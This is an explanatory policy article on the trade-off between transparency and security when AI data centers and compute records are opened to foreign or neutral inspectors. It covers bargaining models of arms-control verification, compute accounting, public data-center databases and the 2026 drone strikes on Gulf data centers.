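# Security risks of opening AI facilities and compute records to outsiders

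## What does opening an AI facility to outsiders involve?

Opening an AI facility means giving people who neither own nor run it some way to learn what hardware it holds and what that hardware is doing. This can range from publishing a single figure about a training run to letting a foreign government attach measuring devices to the machines. Governments and AI companies consider it mainly because of proposals to limit or slow AI development. A competitor has little reason to match a promise to hold back if it cannot check that promise. But an outsider who learns enough to check it may also learn how to attack the site or copy its work. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security trade-off in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

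Opening an AI facility to outsiders involves three parties. The host is the developer or state that opens its facility or records. The rival is the competing state or company that the host hopes to reassure. The inspector is any outsider who gets access, and may come from the rival, a neutral body or a regulator.

### Inside a frontier data center

Developers train the most advanced AI models in data centers full of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors and similar designs that do many multiplications at once. Technicians mount the chips in servers and the servers in racks, which are tall metal cabinets arranged in rows. Very fast network links join the racks, because training divides one job among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results. A large group of chips wired together for one job is called a cluster. For a rough sense of scale, *Verifying International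 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's AI activity, focuses on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

Much of the rest of the site supplies power and cooling. Electricity comes from a substation or a power plant, with batteries and generators as backup. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the buildings need enough chillers, pumps or cooling towers to remove it. This equipment is hard to hide. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that commercial satellites could spot specialized cooling units and that infrared images could reveal the heat of a concealed site. The on-site staff are mostly technicians, guards and contractors. Researchers usually start and monitor their training runs from an office elsewhere,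 so a visitor could walk through every hall without meeting anyone who knows what the machines are computing.

The host of an AI facility has five kinds of secret to protect. The most valuable is probably the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. The second kind is the training methods: the code, the choice and mixing of data, and the many small tricks that get a better model out of the same chips. Someone can memorize these and leave with them, and they may be growing more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing rather than to more of it. If that is right, a rival with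 plenty of chips could gain a lot from a good description of someone else's methods.

Customer data, such as the prompts and files that users send to a model, belong to other people, so the host may have no right to show them to anyone. The problem is more serious for government work. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that a future treaty might have to cover even those uses. The remaining secret is the site's physical weak points, such as which transformer everything depends on, where the coolant enters and when the guards change shift. Baker and colleagues single out models, data and code when they define what confidentiality has to protect, but not layout drawings, which a saboteur might want more.

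### Why a host would offer access

In late 2026, two leading American developers said they had delayed training AI models. OpenAI wrote that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the pretraining of its next model (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.

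Both statements may well be true, but a rival in Beijing, or across San Francisco, has no good way to tell. A cluster that has stopped training occupies the same buildings as before, and its host can use the chips to answer customers' requests instead, so even its electricity use may barely change.

Harack and colleagues write that satellites and spies can show one state roughly what another is doing, such as how much it is investing in computing and power, but cannot reliably show what it is computing. They compare the resulting deadlock to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each has reason to cheat. Baker and colleagues add that one-sided restraint could leave the restrained state at a strategic disadvantage. A host that is holding back therefore has a selfish reason to prove it, since a rival that believes the proof may slow down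 too. Merely announcing restraint is weak evidence, because a host that is cheating has every reason to announce the same thing.

### The degrees of openness

In the most limited form of opening, the host publishes totals, such as how many chips it owns or how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model. For example, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in early December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, many of them far fewer. For comparison, Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup>. A rival can learn from such a figure roughly how much computing is involved, but not where it takes place, and has to take the figure on trust.

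A list of sites gives their locations and usually the number of chips at each. Lying also becomes riskier at this point, because the rival can compare the list with satellite pictures, customs data on chip imports and estimates of power use. Any large data center missing from the list is suspicious in itself. The comparison is not conclusive. Wasil and colleagues note that a determined cheat might build underground or pump the waste heat into a large body of water. Even a complete and honest list doesn't show what the chips are used for.

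To check how a host uses its chips, a rival needs compute records, which include chip inventories, logs of the jobs that ran, power readings and network traffic. Suppose a host declares a cluster of 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours over thirty days. If the job logs account for 5 million, and the power readings suggest that the chips were busy throughout, then the other 2.2 million went to something the host has not declared. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. They treat it as one part of a larger task: confirming that declared uses are what the host says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. The obvious weakness of compute records is that the host writes the logs.

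During a visit, inspectors can check the paperwork against the machines by counting racks and matching serial numbers to the inventory, and they can interview staff. Wasil and colleagues would extend inspections to chip factories and AI developers, where inspectors might read documents, audit training records and possibly review code. But a data center tour mostly shows how many chips are there that day. A rack training a forbidden model looks much like one running a chatbot, and Wasil and colleagues accept that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorized training run. In chemical and nuclear arms control, hosts have accepted visits under managed access, which means agreed limits that let them hide unrelated secrets.

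The deepest degree of access is monitoring equipment that stays in the facility after inspectors leave. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which record quantities such as power use. They also consider security features inside the chips. Both sides would vet the instruments, which would give the rival continuous evidence of what the host uses its chips for. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not faced a serious attempt to defeat it. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computation today, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

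These degrees are ordered by access, and more access is not always more dangerous. A month of detailed job logs may reveal more than an escorted walk through a hall, and a sensor that reports only total power may reveal less than either. A host can also skip degrees, for instance by admitting inspectors to one site while keeping the rest of its site list private.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

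Companies can disclose a lot without opening any facility. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the perplexity of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on this and other measurements, and stay within each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a set milestone. He conceded that publishing these figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought it was worth doing anyway.

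Outsiders drew conclusions within two days. Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to the scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin observed that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to any that exceeded it.

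Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own curve, said that labs rarely share this kind of data, and described three drawbacks of using the measure as a limit. 机器之心 quickly noticed that the charts also included three internal models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released.

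The exchange showed rivals how fast each company was improving and that each had something better in reserve, but not how many chips either company has, where they are, or whether the figures are right. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz points out that differences in data, and in how models split text, make such scores hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could game a perplexity limit. The exchange therefore belongs with published totals, among the forms of openness that reveal least. The harm to the two companies was commercial, and the exchange gave little help to anyone looking for a way into a building or a network.

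### Four harms and the test of added risk

Deeper access exposes a host to further risks. An enemy could use what it learns to bomb or sabotage the site. An inspector, or a device an inspector brings, could provide a way into the computer systems. Somebody could steal the model weights. Inspectors could also pick up collateral information, meaning anything beyond whether the host is complying, such as a training method, a customer's name, or the existence of a military project.

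Showing that one of these harms could happen proves little, because capable states already photograph data centers from orbit, recruit insiders and break into networks. The relevant measure is the added risk, which is the risk that openness creates beyond what an attacker could already learn or do. If p₀ is the chance of a given harm when the host stays closed, p₁ is the chance when it opens up, and D is the damage, then the added risk is (p₁ − p₀) × D. For example, if thieves have a 10% chance of getting the weights in a given year anyway, and inspections raise that to 11%, the inspections account for only one percentage point of the risk. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to come by.

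Even so, the subtraction guards against blaming openness for all of p₁. It also guards against dismissing the effect of openness because an attacker "could find out anyway", when openness might still make the attack cheaper, faster or more likely to succeed. The baseline, p₀, can also change. A developer that delays a training run to better protect its weights, as Anthropic did, presumably thinks its p₀ is too high. Once p₀ falls, any opening that an inspection creates will account for a larger share of the remaining risk. The difference could also be negative if preparing for inspectors leads a host to fix security it had neglected.

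The answer also depends heavily on who the inspector is. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei's principles for legislation include "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These evaluators might see more than any foreign visitor would, but the added risk could still be modest, since the company already trusts its employees with similar access. However, they give a foreign rival little reassurance, because it did not choose them and hears only their conclusion.

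The rival's own officers, by contrast, will believe what they see, but they work for the government with perhaps the strongest motive and the best means to exploit it. Their visit would tell that government almost nothing new about the site's location, which its satellites have already recorded, but it could reveal a great deal about the inside. A neutral body falls somewhere between the two. However, its staff may be loyal to their home countries, and if it reports to all its members, it could pass a secret to states that could not have obtained it on their own.

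## Why can the access that reassures a rival also help it attack?

An inspector who enters a data center to count its chips also sees where the power lines come in, which could help a rival attack it. Governments noticed this transparency-security trade-off with weapons long before anyone proposed inspecting AI. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes that report and models the trade-off mathematically.

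Arms races are expensive, and two states could in principle agree on the division of power that a race would produce, without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect it, but states often refuse. Coe and Vaynman argue that they refuse because inspection can change who would do better in a war.

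### The bargaining model

The model has two states, a host and a rival. The host could build a forbidden weapon, which in the case of AI would mean secretly training a forbidden model, and the rival wants to prevent this. The rival does the inspecting itself. The two states bargain in an endless series of rounds over disputed issues worth a total of 1 each round. Both value later payoffs less, according to a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

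In each round, the rival either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers the host a share. The host decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. Refusal leads to conflict. After accepting, the host may spend k on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. A success becomes known immediately, because a newly armed host wants to use its strength to demand more. A failed attempt may go unnoticed, and the host can try again in the next round. The rival is more likely to detect the attempt if the host is open than if it is closed and the rival must rely on satellites, spies and intercepted messages.

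"Conflict" here includes invasion, limited strikes, covert action, sanctions, and building more weapons in response. Coe and Vaynman treat these as equivalent because each is costly and meant to preserve the rival's relative power.

The model's crucial assumption is that opening up may change what each side would get from a conflict. A rival that has seen inside can choose targets better or recruit people it has met, so its expected result improves or stays the same, while the host's worsens or stays the same. The rival's improvement is the closest thing in the model to added risk.

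If the two sides make no deal, the host stays closed and tries to arm, and the rival either tolerates this or fights. Coe and Vaynman point out in an online appendix that the host stays closed to avoid giving the rival an advantage in a fight, not to hide its arming, which everyone knows about in this situation. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, as the United States found in Iraq.

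### The floor and the ceiling

Under a deal, the host opens up and does not arm, and the rival gives it a better share in return. The model's Proposition 3 states when such a deal can last. Let t be the probability that the rival detects an attempt to arm while the host is open, N the host's value once it is armed, and T the total value of the game, 1/(1 − δ). R is what the rival would get from a conflict that it started while the host was still open, and H is what the host would get from the same conflict. (If the rival would do better by going back to having no deal, the no-deal values take the place of R and H.) Two inequalities must then hold. The one that keeps the host from cheating in secret is

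δ[λ + t(1 − λ)](T − R − H) ≥ δλ(N − H) − k

The right side is the host's temptation: the chance of becoming armed times the gain from it, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what the rival can threaten to take away. T − R − H is the surplus, the value the two sides save by not fighting, and it is the most the rival can offer the host as a reward. The host loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it. A higher t makes this loss more likely, so the inequality sets a floor for t, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

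The host can also quit openly, by shutting its doors and then starting to arm. The rival learns of this at once, but it has lost the chance to attack an open host. If H₀ is what the host gets when the deal has collapsed and its doors are closed, the condition is

1 + δR − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)H₀] ≤ T

The 1 is the value of the current round, which the two sides have already divided when the host quits. The other terms are what each side could get by walking away. If the sum is more than T, no division of the total can keep both sides in the deal. Since R rises as the rival sees more, this inequality sets a ceiling on openness. Coe and Vaynman call it the security requirement.

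No deal is possible when any access that would deter the host from cheating would also tempt the rival to attack. The rival might sincerely promise not to exploit what it learns, but nothing forces it to keep that promise. A host can therefore reject an inspection plan even if it fully intends to comply with the limits.

Coe and Vaynman show that if openness gives the rival no advantage, a deal is always possible and detection never needs to be certain. Inspectors can then resolve the fear of cheating, however tempting the weapon is.

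### An example with numbers

In an example with invented numbers, δ is 0.9, the chance of successful arming is 0.2 per round, and each attempt uses up 0.1. A conflict with a closed host is worth 5 to the rival and 3 to the host, so it destroys 2 of the 10 available. An armed host can expect 9.

Without a deal, this host and rival would fight. If the rival let the host keep trying, the host could count on about 5.4, and its attempts would waste about another 0.4. That would leave the rival at most about 4.2, less than the 5 it gets from conflict.

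Suppose openness gives the rival no advantage, so R stays at 5 and H at 3. The left side of the condition on secret cheating is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8t) × 2, or 0.36 + 1.44t. The right side is 0.9 × 0.2 × 6 − 0.1, or 0.98. The detection probability t must therefore be at least about 0.43, so the rival could miss more than half of all failed attempts and still deter the host. The other condition is R ≤ 5.9, so the rival's prospects in a conflict can improve from 5 to 5.9 before it would rather attack than keep the peace.

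Now suppose that the rival would detect nothing without access, and that access that gives it a detection probability of t also moves a × t of conflict value from the host to the rival. The rival's conflict value, R, becomes 5 + at, and the host's, H, becomes 3 − at.

| Advantage from openness (a) | Floor: lowest t that deters the host | Ceiling: highest t that is safe for the host | Is a deal possible? |
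|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | none | yes |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.91 | yes |
| 5 | no t is high enough | 0.18 | no |

The floor rises with *a* because a rival that could gain more by attacking has to keep more for itself under the deal, which leaves less to reward the host. The floor and the ceiling meet at a detection probability of about 0.54, when *a* is about 1.7. Above that value no deal is possible, so arms control in this example fails once complete openness would improve the rival's prospects in a conflict by about a third. Nobody has measured *a* for a data center, but the example shows that it matters at least as much as the quality of inspections.

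Past negotiations fit this pattern fairly well. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, since civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Britain refused because its Admiralty feared that inspectors would find some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", according to archival records quoted by Coe and Vaynman. An AI developer with poor security would also have a weakness to hide, and so the same motive for keeping inspectors out.

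In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept them on its own soil. Negotiators settled on a much narrower plan for the resulting INF Treaty of 1987, even though they understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under it. In the model's terms, they chose a level of access that was below the ceiling and that they judged to be above the floor.

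### Where AI clusters fall

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when other secrets are kept where inspectors need to look. They contrast a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which could require searching many military bases.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) generalizes this idea to 24 military technologies, using two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on physical features, on how differently states develop and deploy the military and civilian versions, and on how quickly one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A host has to grant more access for a rival to detect cheating when distinguishability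 is low, and a given amount of access exposes more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles | Limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspections, but tolerable ones: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", with almost no agreements: drones, cyber weapons, space technology |

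Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" because they expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in its code, and expect states to refuse to show algorithms that reveal information about many other systems. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

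Their verdict is about AI systems in general and only partly applies to clusters. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Like silos, they are big, fixed and hard to conceal. But a cluster can serve customers, intelligence agencies and military programs with the same chips, just as a biotechnology plant can use the same fermenter for beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

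An observer can easily distinguish a frontier data center from a warehouse, but not a forbidden training run from a permitted one, and the host can switch between them by loading different software. Permitted and forbidden uses are therefore harder to tell apart for clusters than for missiles, and probably than for nuclear plants. Integration is high today, but hosts have some control over it. A cluster used only for declared training, with no customer data or government work, would expose fewer secrets to inspectors than one used for everything. It would still contain model weights and training methods, so inspecting it would be riskier than inspecting a power reactor.

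*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws a more hopeful comparison with nuclear weapons. It concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on AI that needs thousands of specialized chips could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators have handled successfully. States would need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information, and an early, incomplete verification system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. The "dead zone" therefore seems to be a fair description of AI verification with today's tools, but it is probably not a permanent limit.

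### How fear of spying can feed on itself

Better monitoring tools may not solve this problem, because a rival can also use them to spy. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that technologies such as small satellites and AI can make an agreement harder to reach if they improve spying along with monitoring. One factor she considers decisive is whether a state using the technology can control what information it collects and show others what it is and is not collecting.

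Daley builds on both this argument and the bargaining model. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow the other side to monitor it. He describes a loop:

1. The host fears that the rival will learn more than whether it is complying, so it restricts access.
2. With less access, the rival remains unsure about compliance.
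3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

AI speeds up the loop because software that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at inferring other things from harmless-looking data, such as how often a laboratory starts new experiments. The rival can also store what it collects and analyze it years later with stronger models. The host cannot know what those models might extract, so it will tend to assume the worst. In the numerical example, better software could raise both the detection probability and the advantage from openness, and whether this helps or hurts depends on which rises faster.

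Daley offers no measurements, and the loop need not keep escalating. If each new demand for access is smaller than the one before, the two sides eventually reach a stable arrangement. The INF negotiators even reversed the loop, when less intrusive inspections made the host less afraid and the rival decided they were good enough. Daley worries that AI changes too fast for such a settlement to last. A more efficient training method could let a host build a forbidden capability with a permitted amount of computation, and the argument over proof would start again.

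Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring should keep the answer about compliance separate from all other information, both technically and through the rules of the institution that runs it. The host should also be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see does not meet this standard. Nor does a device that reveals little in one reading but a lot over a thousand, so Daley wants engineers to test for leaks when a device is queried repeatedly and when its output is combined with other data.

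In the bargaining model, filterability means learning more about compliance without learning more about how to win a conflict. Perfect filterability would remove the ceiling and make a deal always possible, but Daley does not expect it. He calls it conjecture whether anyone can build filterable monitoring for frontier clusters that holds up against a hostile state, and notes that no rule for inspectors limits what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Coe and Vaynman suggest an institutional version, in which a third party sees everything and reports only whether the host is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating honestly and to keep the rival's spies out.

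### Is the obstacle really domestic politics?

In practice, people argue about where the floor is, though the model treats it as something two governments could calculate. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, and Daley points out that neither number came from seismologists.

*The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher's history of nuclear test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, finds that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. Progress depended on slowly building coalitions within and between states. On this view, a government can use instruments to estimate how large a test it might miss, but only politicians can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

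There is good evidence that the standard for verification can change for political reasons. In the 1970s the United States required "adequate" verification. *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation policy paper from the Reagan years, describes how the administration replaced this with the stricter test of "effective" verification and put more emphasis on inspections inside the other country. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) examines the renegotiation, between 1982 and 1990, of two nuclear testing treaties that both superpowers had observed since 1977 without ratifying. The talks produced new verification procedures, but they also showed how people can misuse technical arguments to serve a political agenda.

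Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe. If a host could safely accept very intrusive inspections, it would, and the hawks on the other side would have nothing left to complain about. This reply has some force, because hawks who demand more proof have no power when the host can easily provide it.

But the word "only" is too strong, and some of Coe and Vaynman's own evidence counts against it. They argue that the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the late 1980s largely because its political leaders came to believe that the armed forces were resisting them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. If so, the trade-off had looked severe partly because the armed forces had their own interests in describing it that way. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the rival's gain from access is a fact about military power, but their historical chapters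 cover what officials believed about that gain, and politics affects those beliefs. The same could easily happen with AI, since a company that dislikes regulation has a strong incentive to describe every inspector as a thief, and an outsider would find it hard to tell how much of this is true.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the trade-off is the obstacle, negotiators need better devices. If the dispute is over what counts as adequate, they need to agree early on how large a violation the system must catch and how quickly, before opponents can raise the standard. Daley recommends both, along with joint tests of possible ways to cheat, using scenarios the parties have agreed on beforehand. He thinks these steps would slow the loop but not stop it.

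### What the model assumes

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring costs nothing and that the rival never mistakes honest behavior for cheating, but they argue that modest costs and occasional false alarms would not change the main result. In the basic version, only one side can arm. Their appendix lets both sides arm and inspect each other, and finds that if the trade-off is too severe for either side, they cannot reach a deal in which both open up. For the United States and China, this means that the more secretive or more vulnerable of the two could block an agreement that the other would accept.

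Other assumptions are more troubling for AI. In the model, when a host ends access, the rival loses its advantage and both sides return to their earlier conflict values. A real rival would remember what it had learned. The host can change its guard schedule in a day, but it needs far longer to move a substation and can never recall stolen weights. Opening up even once may therefore harm the host more than it does in the model, and the host would have to worry that the rival will offer less generous terms as soon as it has what it wanted.

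The model also counts harm from exposure only when it comes through conflict. A rival that quietly copies a training method but otherwise keeps the agreement has harmed the host without starting a conflict. The model fits bombing, sabotage and an arms race that stolen knowledge makes cheaper well, but it doesn't fit theft during a lasting peace, which may be an AI company's largest worry.

In the model, all the values are also common knowledge, so each side knows what the other would gain from a conflict and how likely an attempt to arm is to succeed. Military planners can roughly estimate these values for missiles. For AI systems that do not exist yet, the two governments could disagree wildly, and one could reject as dangerous a deal that the other considered obviously safe.

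### Does a race for a lasting AI lead fit the model?

Many people who worry about an AI race think that the first state to build a sufficiently advanced system could gain a permanent advantage. In the model, this makes N, the value of being armed, very large. Coe and Vaynman say that even then a deal is possible if openness gives the rival no military advantage. This result assumes that rounds are short, so the host has little chance of arming before the rival can react.

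In the numerical example, if openness gives no advantage and the chance of success in a single round rises from 0.2 to above about 0.35, even certain detection fails to deter the host, because it is too likely to finish before the rival responds. For AI, the equivalent is a secret training run that produces a decisive system within weeks, while the rival needs months to restart its own program.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how this margin might shrink in a pause between a leading country and a follower. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later makes faster progress. With his illustrative numbers, the follower needs 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheats at the start, but only 5.7 months if it waits two years. Deterring it takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the resources used for monitoring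 are worth more than the cooperation. Gan counts only those resources and leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. Including it would probably end the agreement sooner, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating would keep increasing while the amount a country could safely allow stayed the same.

A state can also abandon an agreement openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an agreement based on verification may look less stable because states can suddenly abandon it. The paper argues that stability depends on how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race. The model's ceiling has to allow for this kind of open exit, and inspectors can do nothing about it except report it quickly.

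The leader may not want a deal. Daley limits his proposal to cases where neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large lead would be decisive, early warning helps the state that is behind, and the leader has no reason to provide it. In the model, the rival can compensate the leader for holding back, but it is hard to see what it could offer in exchange for permanent supremacy.

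A shared danger would make the bargain easier. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Both states prefer mutual restraint, and each races only if it expects the other to. Avoiding the race is then worth more to both sides, so the surplus grows. In the example, taking half a point off each side's conflict value lowers the floor from 0.43 to about 0.25, even if an armed host can still expect 9. The prospects for opening up therefore depend partly on whether the leader believes that even winning could be a disaster.

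Inspections could also reveal how far ahead the host is. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the rival already knows what arming would be worth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but doubts that they would readily do so over AI, since policymakers may dismiss the idea as science fiction. States would be more likely to take the risk if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself at an accelerating rate, and an inspector inside the leading laboratory might provide evidence of this.

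Access could instead make an attack less likely if the inspector found that the host really was holding back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a worried adversary may refrain from attacking, even without proof that it will always be safe, if it becomes somewhat more confident that the leader will not overrun it and that confidence lasts until the strategic situation changes.

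## Does disclosing where data centers are make them easier to attack?

A host has reason to withhold a list of data centers, since attackers could use it to choose targets. Whether withholding it protects anything depends on what the list would contain. An attacker who knows a site's location knows where to aim. One who also knows the layout, meaning the power and cooling equipment and what depends on it, can choose which part to hit. The site's function, meaning the work that runs there, determines whether an attack is worth the trouble. Timing, such as when a building opens or a training run ends, helps the attacker decide when to act. Outsiders already know a lot about locations and layouts but surprisingly little about function.

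### What outsiders already know

Epoch AI, an AI research group, keeps an open database of AI data centers, compiled from satellite pictures, permits, news and company statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes an early version that tracked 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the database's share of world capacity at 46% as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the group also has to estimate the world total, from chip sales. An intelligence service with its own satellites and spies presumably knows more than a small organization can learn with commercial pictures.

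Finding large AI data centers is fairly simple. After a news report mentioned Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Outdoor power and cooling equipment also makes large AI data centers easy to tell apart from warehouses and factories.

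Anyone who finds a site this way therefore learns much of its layout. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit. American air-quality permits usually give the number and size of the backup generators, and the applications often include blueprints. But Epoch AI once credited a Microsoft site in Wisconsin with an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Overhead images also don't show which pumps have a spare or how the site copes when a supply fails, and those are probably the details still worth hiding.

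Construction is easy to follow from month to month because free satellite pictures show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. The pictures don't show when a training run starts. Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis, it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data center or how much of it they use, because rental deals between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret.

| | What outsiders can often learn already | What a host's disclosure could add |
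|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Many of the largest sites, especially in the United States | Small, disguised or obscure sites |
| **Layout** | Outdoor power and cooling equipment, sometimes blueprints | Indoor equipment and backup arrangements |
| **Function** | Often little, sometimes not even the main user | Which site does the work that the rival fears |
| **Timing** | Stages of construction | When training runs start and end |

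Confirming the location of a huge campus therefore adds almost no risk of attack by a major power. A complete list could add more, because it could include sites that outsiders haven't found. Epoch AI expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and one of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside that would help identify it. The added risk is also larger if the attacker depends on public information, as a terrorist group might. *Data Center Warfare*, a commentary from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, predicts that terrorist groups will see data centers as symbols of the West and so as prime targets.

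### The 2026 strikes in the Gulf

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Before dawn the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that, according to AWS, a drone landing nearby also damaged a third site, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places firefighting water caused more damage. Analysts generally consider this the first time a state deliberately attacked commercial data centers from the air in a war.

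AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centers kept separate so that one failure does not stop them all. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that two of the three zones in the UAE went offline for more than 24 hours, which disrupted banks, payment companies and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS's Bahrain region was still effectively offline in September, when the company announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. By then, most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy.

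On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also hit a data center in Tehran that belonged to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to a press report cited in Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*.

Later attacks are harder to establish:

- **April 1, Bahrain.** The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon data center. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed only that an Iranian attack had started a fire at a company's facility, and named neither the company nor the type of building.
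- **April 2, Dubai.** Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center. Dubai's media office called this "fake news", then acknowledged a day later that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building, as w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) recounts. The Modern War Institute commentary nevertheless treats damage to an Oracle data center as a fact.
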